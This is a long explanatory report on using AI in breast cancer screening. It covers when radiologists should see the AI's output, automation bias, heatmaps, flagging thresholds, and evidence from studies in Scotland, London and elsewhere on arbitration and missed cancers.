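In double reading, showing the radiologist the AI's output can raise the radiologist's own sensitivity and still reduce the number of cancers the two flag between them. If the AI is the second reader, the women it flags go to arbitration whether or not the radiologist agrees, so the radiologist's gain on those cancers adds little unless a second flag helps persuade the arbitrators. The radiologist mainly contributes by finding cancers the AI misses, and seeing the output makes the radiologist less likely to find them. Suppose the AI flags 53 of 60 cancers and misses seven. At the Nottingham rates, a radiologist finds five of the seven without seeing the AI's output and fewer than three after seeing it. Together, the radiologist and AI would flag 58 cancers if they read separately and about 56 if the radiologist sees the output first.

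## Whether the radiologist should read before seeing the AI's result

A programme can hide the AI's result until the radiologist has judged the mammogram, to try to keep the radiologist's opinion separate from the AI's. Researchers who study automation bias often recommend this. How well it works depends on whether the radiologist may change the opinion after seeing the AI's result and, if so, which version the programme counts.

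### Four ways to time the result

| When the radiologist sees the AI's result | What happens | What the AI's result cannot have influenced |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | The radiologist reads the mammogram with the AI's marks or scores on display and gives one opinion | Nothing |
| After a recorded first opinion | The radiologist reads, records an opinion, then sees the AI's result and may revise | The first opinion |
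| At arbitration | The radiologist's opinion is final, and the arbitrators see the AI's result if anyone flags the case | The radiologist's opinion, but not the arbitrators' decision |
| Never | The radiologist's opinion is final, and other people or a fixed rule combine it with the AI's | The radiologist's opinion, which they cannot abandon later |

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* calls the approach "concurrent-reader" when the AI's result is there from the start and "second-reader" when it appears after the radiologist's first read. These names can mislead, because a "second-reader" AI only prompts the radiologist to look again and does not replace the second human reader.

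If radiologists see the AI's result from the start, there is no record of what they would have decided alone, and the result can influence them strongly. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the software alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. When pairs of radiologists used it, their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78% and their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. Both measures moved roughly halfway to the software's own figures.

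The appeal of showing the AI's result first is speed, and the readers in that experiment were faster with AI. But in an earlier study that the paper cites, readers took 63 seconds without AI and 72 with it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) summarises research on older CAD software, including a study in which radiologists who saw the software's marks from the start read faster but found fewer cancers.

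Asking for the radiologist's opinion before showing the AI's result probably takes longer, because the radiologist has to return to a finished case. A programme could limit the extra time by reopening only the cases where the two opinions differ. An average radiologist and the software would have disagreed about roughly 1,600 of 15,356 women, or about one in ten, based on the German screening unit's figures.

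Telling radiologists to look first may not be enough. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers in the MASAI trial went through each mammogram without the software's marks and then with them. Readers in the English CAD experiment of 2004 had a similar instruction, but they still found fewer of the cancers the software had not marked than readers without CAD did. A recorded opinion at least shows what the radiologist thought before seeing the marks.

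Withholding the AI's result until arbitration adds no time to the first reader's work, but it gives the arbitrators more work. In the German unit, replacing one radiologist with the software would have increased the number of arbitration cases by about a third. Both readers there also sat on the arbitration panel and could see the software's result, so they could still drop their own flags.

A radiologist who never sees the AI's result cannot overrule its flags. The Dutch region had a similar arrangement with two human readers, in which either reader's flag was enough for a recall. According to Coolen and colleagues, its blinded second readers raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. Under the same rule, the German software would have sent 8% of women for further tests on its flags alone, so a programme that skips arbitration saves time but recalls more women. European guidelines once recommended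 blinding human second readers, but the most recent version that Cooper and colleagues cite recommends it only for research studies.

### Six radiologists and the altered ratings

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan compared the two orders in a study published in *European Radiology* in 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with an AI's BI-RADS-like rating, and with the rating plus a heatmap. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

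When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed a wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they formed their own opinion first, they gave up a correct opinion for the AI's wrong rating in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

The gap is only four cases. If every case were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 percentage points in favour of showing the AI first to 12 points in favour of reading first. The real uncertainty is greater because the same six people gave all the answers. The study therefore cannot rule out an effect of reading order, but it shows that reading first falls far short of full protection.

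The two rates also count different things. A radiologist who agrees with a wrong rating might have chosen it anyway, so some of the 65 cases may be ordinary mistakes, whereas in the 61 cases the radiologist had already got the answer right. The 61 also seem to be counted out of all 180 cases read in that order (six readers and 60 altered ratings make 360 cases, or 180 for each order), including those where the radiologist's first opinion was wrong and there was no correct opinion to give up. Both points suggest that the AI may have done as much damage when it came second as when it came first.

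Pesapane's team still recommends that radiologists read unaided first and record their impression. The record may matter more than the order of reading, because in the 61 cases the radiologist had reached the right answer before seeing the AI's wrong one. A programme that had recorded that first answer could still have used it.

In the earlier example of 60 women with cancer, the radiologist and the AI together flag 58 if they read separately, including five whom only the radiologist flags. If the radiologist then sees the AI's result and withdraws a third of those five flags, the total falls to about 56, the same as when the AI's result is visible from the start. The total stays at 58 if the programme counts the radiologist's first opinion. The one-third figure comes from an experiment with artificial errors, so the loss in practice could be quite different.

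### Readers who hardly changed their minds

In another experiment, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's result almost always kept their answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's result from the start, and eight saw it only after giving a provisional answer. Those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the number that disagreed with the AI.

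Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's for 91% of findings when they saw its result at once and 89% when they answered first. The difference looks small partly because most findings were absent. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, and the difference is clearer near that threshold, where findings just above and just below should look much alike. Radiologists who saw the flags at once reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below. Those who answered first reported 40% and 25%. Seeing the flags at once thus widened the gap from 15 to 28 percentage points.

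Reading first reduced the AI's influence on radiologists both when it was right and when it was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which they expected experts to agree. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its result at once were right 96% of the time, and those who answered first were right 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. At these rates, showing the AI's result at once adds two points when the AI is right and loses four when it is wrong, so it improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. This AI was right about 94% of all findings. Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI's result shown at once and 90% with it shown later, a difference that chance could easily explain.

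In double reading, though, the radiologist's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong matters more than their average accuracy, and readers who answered before seeing the AI's result did better on those cases.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's result took no longer than the other group, and both averaged about 190 seconds per image. But they liked the process less. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it lower for speed. Reading a screening mammogram takes much less than 190 seconds, so a second step could feel more burdensome in screening.

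The results differ from Milan's partly because they were calculated differently. Pesapane's team counted only cases with a wrong rating, whereas the 5% covers every disagreement with the AI, right or wrong. A shift of one category is also easier to accept than a change from "absent" to "present". Results from other studies fall in between. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents who saw the AI's output beside their own earlier answer changed the category in 9.7% of readings. No group reread the images without AI, so some of these changes may have happened anyway. In a study of lung scans, *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists who had seen the AI's output changed the nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments and their follow-up advice in 12.

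Pathologists moved much further. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used a measure called the weight of advice, which in its basic form is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The experts averaged 0.51 on a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this improved their answer, and they moved further under time pressure.

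A radiologist who sees the AI's estimate can sensibly move halfway towards it if both estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, because averaging cancels part of the error. But the radiologist's revised estimate is then no longer a separate opinion. If a programme averaged it with the AI's estimate again, the AI's estimate would have three quarters of the weight.

The most favourable result for reading first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, in which physicians diagnosed cases from clinical information while thinking aloud. They did best when the AI's advice came after their own first diagnosis, less well when it came with the case, and worst without AI. Those who diagnosed first processed the information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling right advice from wrong. A mark on a mammogram comes with no reasoning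 to check, so reading first may not bring the same benefit in screening.

### Whether to allow revisions

If the AI is the second reader, showing its result to the radiologist before arbitration is likely to change the outcome only for women whom the radiologist alone flagged, because the radiologist may withdraw those flags. Women the AI flagged go to arbitration whatever the radiologist thinks. If neither flagged a woman, the radiologist is unlikely to flag her after learning that the AI agrees.

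The Swedish experiment gives an idea of the effect of such withdrawals, although its readers saw the AI's output from the start of a second session. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* counted 168 changes from flagged to not flagged between the readers' first session and the second, six weeks later, and only six in the other direction. Of the 168 changes, 111 were for women without cancer and 57 were for women with it. Some of the changes would probably have happened without AI, because people do not read the same image identically twice.

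Half of those women had cancer. In a programme where six in 1,000 do, the same rates would remove about 320 false flags for every cancer lost. This ratio overstates the benefit of withdrawals, because the readers had flagged a third of the healthy women, many times more than in ordinary screening. For comparison, the additional AI reader in the German unit led to about 86 more arbitration cases for each extra cancer found. Refusing withdrawals would keep some cancers from being missed, but nobody has measured how many arbitration cases it would add for each one in routine use.

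Requiring radiologists to lock in an opinion before seeing the AI's result prevents them from copying it, but they may still search less carefully because they know the AI will check the same mammogram. These experiments did not test whether this happens.

### Whether heatmaps help readers resist wrong advice

In Milan, adding heatmaps roughly halved both kinds of error. The heatmaps used Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed a wrong AI rating in 32 of 180 cases (17.8%) when the rating came first, and gave up a correct opinion in 31 of 180 (17.2%) when it came second. Among the least experienced radiologists, a group of only two, heatmaps reduced the error rate from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI's rating came first.

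The effect may be smaller in a clinic. The heatmap session came last, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. AuntMinnieEurope also reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 for the AI-first cases, which would reduce a rate of 36% to about 24%, not 18%. The researchers had also altered the ratings. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a rating raised to "suspicious" could have appeared beside an image with no strongly coloured spot, which would have revealed the error. When real software makes a mistake, the heatmap reflects the same mistaken analysis.

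The study also took place at one centre, half of its cases were malignant, and its AI was wrong 30% of the time, which would make it unfit for screening. Pesapane's team presents the results as evidence that wrong advice sways radiologists and that design can reduce this effect, not as an estimate of how often it happens.

A larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that explaining the AI's suggestions did not significantly change radiologists' errors. The 92 radiologists rated 15 mammograms with simulated suggestions, 27% of which were wrong. Some saw only the suggestion, while others could also open a heatmap, or a heatmap and a chart of features such as shape and density. Across all groups, radiologists rated 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. As in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the right and wrong suggestions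 accompanied different images, so the gap does not measure the harm done by the advice.

The participants opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could. But more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and they may have been less able than the Milan specialists to judge what the colours meant. A short video about the pitfalls of AI made no significant difference either.

Smaller studies add little support for heatmaps alone. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not make four radiologists more accurate at judging whether suspicious findings were malignant. In the lung study, the type of AI output had no significant effect on radiologists' assessments.

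### Telling readers that the first opinion came from an AI

If a radiologist does see an earlier opinion, it may matter whether they know it came from software. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with mammograms of 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. Five radiologists and a commercial AI made the first readings. Four other radiologists then each read all the cases with one first reader's marks in view and made the final decision. The researchers randomised whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader was told which. The marks looked the same either way.

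When the second readers knew the source of the first reading, they corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of readings, against 13.6% when they didn't know it. The paper describes these rates once as covering all first readings and once as covering only the AI's. The reported test statistic fits the second description, with 440 readings in each group. All the second readers had received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures, which is most useful to someone who knows which marks are the AI's.

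Second readers also corrected the AI's errors more readily than the radiologists' errors. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a first reading by the AI as after an equally accurate one by a radiologist. Sossavi and colleagues see this as a sign that second readers scrutinized the AI's readings more closely. Another explanation is that the AI's errors were easier to spot. Of its 304 false marks, 33 were on large benign calcium deposits and 23 were on tissue where two experts could find nothing unusual. Second readers rejected 63% of the false marks on large calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

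Even so, the final decisions were less accurate with the AI first (80.8%) than with a radiologist first (85.0%). The AI alone was less accurate than the radiologists. The researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity (83.6% against 84.3%), but its specificity was only 71.5%, compared with their 84.5%. The second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms, raising specificity to 79.5%, but it was 83.6% when a radiologist read first. In ordinary screening, these rates would mean recalling 20.8% of women with the AI first and 16.8% with a radiologist first. Both figures are several times higher than in real programmes, probably in part because the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

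Final sensitivity was also lower when the AI read first (85.2%) than when a radiologist did (90.7%). Under-reliance on the AI accounts for this gap. The second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a radiologist had marked. The published percentages imply 196 readings of breasts with cancer in the AI-first group, of which the second readers got 167 right. Accepting the 13 marks would have raised that to 180, or 92%.

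Seven of these dismissals happened when the second reader knew the source and six when they did not, so disclosure had no visible effect. Most of the cancers were small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that poorly fitting boxes and the many false alarms around the true ones may have contributed to the dismissals.

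## How often the AI should flag, and what a flag should show

A programme can raise the AI's threshold to get fewer false marks than in the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, but the AI then misses more cancers. The best threshold depends on what happens to the women the AI flags and on who else looks at the mammograms it does not flag.

### From region scores to a flag

Some AI programs score each suspicious region and use the highest score for the whole examination. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) reports a Danish test of a version of Transpara that scores regions from 1 to 98 and converts the highest score into an examination score from 0 to 10. Lunit recommends recalling any woman with a region that scores at least 10 out of 100.

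Under this rule, a single region is enough to flag a woman, and that region may not be the cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, ran Lunit's software on a test set for British screening readers. In one breast, the software found the cancer, a 17-millimetre distortion, but scored it 7. It flagged the breast because it gave a score of 15 to a spot behind the nipple that hardly any human reader had marked. Most accuracy studies would count this as a detected cancer, although the woman might have had a biopsy in the wrong place.

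Such mismatches affected only five of the 318 breasts with cancer in the test set, but they seem to be more common among cancers that human readers miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five English screening services. The AI flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but it marked the exact site of the cancer in only 58% of them.

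### What a lower threshold costs

The number of women an AI flags is

flags = women with cancer × sensitivity + women without cancer × (1 − specificity)

For the 10,000 women in the earlier example, 60 of whom have cancer, two plausible operating points give these results:

| | More sensitive setting | More specific setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Cancers flagged | 51 | 48 |
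| Women flagged without cancer | 994 | 497 |
| All flags | 1,045 | 545 |
| PPV | 4.9% | 8.8% |

The more sensitive setting flags 500 more women, three of whom have cancer. The PPV of these extra flags is 0.6%, far below the 4.9% for all flags at that setting. Lowering the threshold adds mammograms that the AI scores as less suspicious, so the average PPV overstates how often the extra flags find cancer.

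Both settings are fairly optimistic. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and found an average sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%. The threshold can also change the number of flags much more than it does in this example. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes a Californian study of 26,693 digital mammograms in which radiologists recalled 7.2%. Transpara flagged 14% of the mammograms if only its highest risk category counted as a flag, and 41.8% if the middle category counted too.

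In double reading, the human reader already finds some of the extra cancers that the AI flags at a lower threshold. Elhakim and colleagues simulated replacing the first reader with Transpara in 257,671 past examinations, using two thresholds. Transpara alone flagged 1,301 cancers at the lower threshold (9.57) and 1,197 at the higher one (9.71), a difference of 104. After the second reader and arbitration, the difference fell to 33. For each of those 33 cancers, the lower threshold led to roughly 85 more arbitration cases and 50 more recalls. The arbitration and recall figures are estimates, because the researchers had to simulate many of the arbitration decisions.

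### GEMINI: 1,345 extra reviews

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, measured the cost of extra flags in a working service. Their study, GEMINI, covered 10,889 women screened in north-east Scotland between February and October 2023. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's opinion. The researchers released that opinion only when the AI had flagged a woman whom routine double reading had decided not to recall. Two or three senior readers then reviewed her mammogram, with up to three suspicious regions outlined in yellow on each view.

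Routine reading found 106 cancers. The AI's flags led to 1,345 extra reviews and 55 extra recalls, which detected 11 more cancers, an increase of 10.4%. One in five of the extra recalls found cancer, about the same as the centre's usual positive predictive value of 21.9%. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade carcinoma in situ. Arbitration had already cleared four of the 11 women.

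| Length of review | Reviews | Recalls | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The panel needed 30 seconds or less for 63% of the extra reviews. These reviews add to overall reading time because they come on top of the ordinary readings, though de Vries and colleagues argue that they don't, since about 90% took no longer than an ordinary reading. Going by the table, the panel spent at most about 18 hours on them, or 100 minutes per extra cancer detected, with two or three senior readers working during each of those hours.

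The panel dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 flags. In 53.6% of these cases, earlier mammograms showed that the area had not noticeably changed. In another 30.2% the outlined region looked benign, and in 7.0% it contained calcium in a blood vessel. Surgical scars accounted for 2.6%, and 1.6% were spots that previous tests had cleared. The readers saw no lesion at all in only 2.4% of cases. The AI therefore mostly marked real structures, and readers often recognised them as harmless from earlier images that the software had not used.

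De Vries and colleagues take the quick dismissals as evidence that senior readers could judge the AI's flags critically. But readers might also dismiss flags quickly out of habit if they expect almost all of them to be false. The women's three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not yet available, but it should show whether the panel dismissed any visible cancers.

The results also leave out many women. A computer fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the AI could not read about a tenth of the remaining examinations. Cancer detection and recall rates were similar with and without the fault, so it probably did not bias the results. But women whose images the AI cannot read would not benefit from it, so the gain across a whole programme would be smaller than 10.4%.

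### One live workflow and sixteen others

GEMINI compared 17 ways of using the AI, but only the extra reviews took place in practice. The researchers simulated the rest by combining the AI's recorded opinions with decisions the human readers had already made. The table shows five of these workflows, with changes relative to routine double reading.

| Workflow | Live or simulated | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
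|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of AI flags | Live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra review, stricter threshold | Simulated | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | Simulated | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| AI replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader pass the mammogram | Simulated | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| The previous workflow plus extra review of AI flags | Partly live | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

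De Vries and colleagues chose the last of these as the main workflow before the study began. The saving is 31% if one person does each extra review, 25% if two people do, and 19% if three do. The simulations assume that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew that no other person would read most women's mammograms.

The main workflow used two thresholds for the same AI score. The lower, more sensitive one determined whether the AI could replace the second human reader, and the higher one triggered an extra review. If the AI wrongly passes a mammogram in place of the second reader, only one person has looked at it. Failing to trigger an extra review leaves the woman no worse off than under routine screening, because two people have already read her mammogram.

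### Missed prompts and tired readers

Experiments on automation bias support using a sensitive AI. In the Nottingham eye-tracking study, missed prompts did more harm than false ones, so the researchers want developers to prioritise reducing missed prompts, according to AuntMinnie. They also warn against adding prompts, because the median reading time was 34 seconds for mammograms with four or more prompts and 25 seconds for those with none. However, mammograms with many prompts may also be harder to read. Lowering the AI's threshold reduces missed prompts but adds prompts overall, so meeting both demands requires a more accurate AI.

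But a screening service's workload limits how many women the AI can flag. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) evaluated an AI from the same company as GEMINI's as an additional reader at four Hungarian sites. In two pilot phases, the AI sent 10.6% and 11.2% of women for extra review. The sites then raised the flagging threshold to fit their workload, and the share fell to 7.4%. The number of extra cancers found also fell, from 1.6 and 1.4 per 1,000 women in the pilots to 0.7. The higher threshold may not explain the whole drop, because the phases covered different women and periods, and each added only 6 to 13 cancers.

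Both studies also simulated a stricter threshold using the flags they had already reviewed, so the comparison covers the same women:

| | Reviews | Recalls | Extra cancers | Reviews per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, live | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 |
| Scotland, stricter threshold | 896 | 45 | 10 | 90 |
| Hungary, live | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 |
| Hungary, stricter threshold | 457 | 24 | 10 | 46 |

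Finding the eleventh cancer required 449 extra reviews in Scotland and 729 in Hungary. These figures are very uncertain because each depends on one woman, but they suggest that an additional reader can flag much less often and still find most of the extra cancers. The stricter setting may work better in practice than in the simulations, because reviewers who see fewer false flags might take each one more seriously. The simulations assume that reviewers would judge the remaining flags in the same way.

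The conflict between missed prompts and workload is greatest in decision support, where the radiologist sees the AI's output. If the radiologist never sees the output of an AI second reader, missing marks cannot mislead them, so the Nottingham results are not a reason to lower that AI's threshold. It still needs to be fairly sensitive, because it replaces a human reader who would have found some of the cancers the radiologist misses.

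### Arbitration rules and local thresholds

The consequences of a false flag also depend on the programme's arbitration rule. In the example of 10,000 women, the first reader wrongly flags 398. If the AI's false flags overlap with these only by chance, the two together flag about 1,350 healthy women at the AI's more sensitive setting and 875 at its more specific one. Two human readers would flag about 590.

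Under the Dutch region's rule, all of these women would come back for tests, so a programme without arbitration needs a very specific AI. If a panel discusses every flag, it can spare most of them a recall, but it has to review all their mammograms. If it discusses only disagreements, it reviews slightly fewer cases, but the women whom both the reader and the AI wrongly flag are recalled without discussion. That would be about 40 women at the sensitive setting and 20 at the specific one, and more if the reader and the AI tend to flag the same harmless findings.

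The five English services that Kelly and colleagues studied had different rules and arbitrated between 2.7% and 12.1% of cases. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each service to get the highest sensitivity its recall and arbitration capacity allowed. In their simulation, replacing one of the two human readers with the AI reduced total reading time by 32% but increased arbitration readings by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The time saved may not be available for the extra arbitration, because in some services radiographers read screening mammograms but do not arbitrate.

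Even a threshold chosen for a particular service can soon be wrong. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at two London services without showing its results to the readers. They wanted its recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and arbitration to stay below two and a half times its usual rate. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The researchers raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The first readers recalled 4.7% at both services, so the AI was still well over the two-point limit at the second.

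The original thresholds came from mammograms taken about eight years earlier, and the equipment had since changed. In the retrospective data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. The problem was milder in GEMINI, where the AI flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in earlier data from the same centre. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the software, but the team did not have time.

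### What a flag should show

Whoever reviews a flag needs to know the location of the AI's finding, because without it a panel cannot tell whether the AI and a radiologist agree. *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI* (Hall, 2025) describes a study of 3,183 examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The AI and the radiologist both raised a false alarm in 71 examinations, but they had at least one finding in common in only 46 of them. In the other 25 they marked different findings, and a programme that compared only their overall results would have counted this as agreement.

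The location of the AI's mark also matters after the recall. Taib and colleagues describe a British woman who had surgery for what doctors thought was a single tumour. The AI had marked a second region on her screening mammogram, but her readers had not seen its output. When a later review brought her back, doctors found more cancer and removed the rest of the breast. If her doctors had considered the second mark at the start, she might have needed only one operation.

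Marking every region that the AI rates as slightly suspicious would be counterproductive. In the tomosynthesis study, the AI and the radiologists had the same false alarm rate per examination (10%), but the AI's false alarms contained 932 separate findings and the radiologists' only 315. A programme that limits only the number of flagged women can therefore still overload its readers with marks. One solution is GEMINI's limit of three regions per view, but a cancer would go unmarked if three harmless spots in the same view scored higher.

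The appearance of a mark may also affect recall decisions. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a study of older CAD software, readers were more likely to recall women whose mammograms had larger marks, whether or not the women had cancer. Larger marks may have been on more conspicuous findings, so the study does not prove that size itself influenced readers. Until someone tests this directly, outlining the finding closely seems safer than varying the size of a symbol.

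Stating the type of lesion would help reviewers check a flag quickly. A picture in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* shows the display used in the Dutch eye-tracking study, which marked calcifications with diamonds and soft-tissue lesions with circles, and coloured region scores by risk. Benign calcifications made up 40% of the AI's false findings in the tomosynthesis study, and the GEMINI panel dismissed about 90 flags because of calcium in blood vessels. If software can identify these harmless types reliably, it would be better not to flag them. English services also need to know the lesion type for practical reasons. Kelly and colleagues found that the national screening software required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not provide.

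Letting the AI compare mammograms with earlier ones would probably reduce false flags the most. Radiologists avoid some false alarms this way, but the AI in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025), for instance, considers only the current examination. In Kelly and colleagues' results, human first readers recalled 11.8% of women at their first screens, with no earlier images to compare, and the AI flagged 7.1%. The overall rates imply that at later screens the human rate dropped to about 4.5%, while the AI's barely changed, at about 6.4%. Women at later screens differ in other ways, such as age, but the AI's steady rate suggests that most of the drop in the human rate comes from having earlier images.

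If GEMINI's AI could have recognised every case that the panel dismissed as unchanged, extra reviews would have fallen from 1,345 to about 650. Real software would avoid fewer reviews, and it could miss slow-growing cancers if it treated every stable finding as harmless. Researchers are working on methods to detect changes, and *Subtraction of Temporally Sequential Digital Mammograms* describes one that subtracts the old image from the new one. Until such methods are reliable, the display could at least open the earlier mammogram at the flagged spot, since the reviewer will usually want to check it.

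## What happens when the AI and the radiologist disagree

When an AI second reader flags a woman the radiologist has passed, the arbitrators decide whether to recall her. If they dismiss the flag, she waits for her next screening invitation, even if the AI was right. In the earlier example of 60 women with cancer, the radiologist flags 45 and the AI adds 13. If arbitrators dismissed half of those 13, the programme would find 51 or 52 cancers instead of 58.

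In most studies of AI second readers, researchers have had to guess what arbitrators would do. Elhakim and colleagues simulated many of these decisions, and the GEMINI team simulated every workflow except the extra reviews. But real arbitrators usually know which flags came from the AI and may treat them differently from a colleague's.

### London arbitrators and 50,000 past screens

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had people make these decisions. They used past mammograms, mostly from 2016, of 50,000 women at two NHS screening centres in London. Google's AI, which Kelly and colleagues also tested, could not process 8.7% of them, for instance because the woman had implants or the examination did not have exactly four images. After a few more exclusions, 45,602 women remained.

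The researchers compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. The human arm used the original opinions of the first and second readers. In the AI arm, the AI's opinion replaced the second reader's. One centre arbitrates only disagreements and the other arbitrates every flagged case, and the researchers kept both rules. Working in pairs, 22 readers from the two centres arbitrated the resulting 8,732 cases. They looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the regions the AI had outlined. They did not see the AI's scores.

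After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two people, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. The AI arm therefore met the study's main test of being no more than five percentage points worse on either measure. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Of the 723 cancers, 352 were found at the original screening, 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were found at the next screening round three years later.

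| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | One person and AI, before arbitration | One person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
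| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 of the women with cancer and the human arm 403, a difference of 70. After arbitration, the totals were 356 and 347, a difference of nine. The arbitrators removed nearly all of the AI's advantage, which came from interval and next-round cancers. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with the AI did not lead to earlier detection.

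The first row of the table shows how much arbitration depends on who does it. Screening found cancer in all 352 women, so all of them had been recalled in real life. Yet the study's arbitrators decided not to recall 26 of them in the human arm, where no AI was involved. They may have decided differently partly because no woman's care depended on their answer.

The AI arm needed 46% fewer human readings, allowing for the women whose images the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. They more than doubled at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, from 891 to 2,158, and rose by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Under the same assumption, the published counts give a reduction of only about a third.

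### The 93 cancers that arbitrators dismissed

The AI flagged 93 women with cancer whom the arbitrators then decided not to recall. Screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

Experts had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of the 93 women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
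| The cancer and other regions | 20 |
| One of several cancers, but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the last group, the woman did have cancer, but the arbitrators were right to reject the AI's mark because it was in the wrong place. Kelly and colleagues found the same problem in interval cancers. Across the London study, the AI flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, but only 16% and 15% when the mark also had to be in the right place. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a different AI gave a raised score to 27 of 46 interval cancers and marked the right spot in 16. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covered women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. The AI in that study gave ten interval cancers a raised score but marked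 only three of them correctly.

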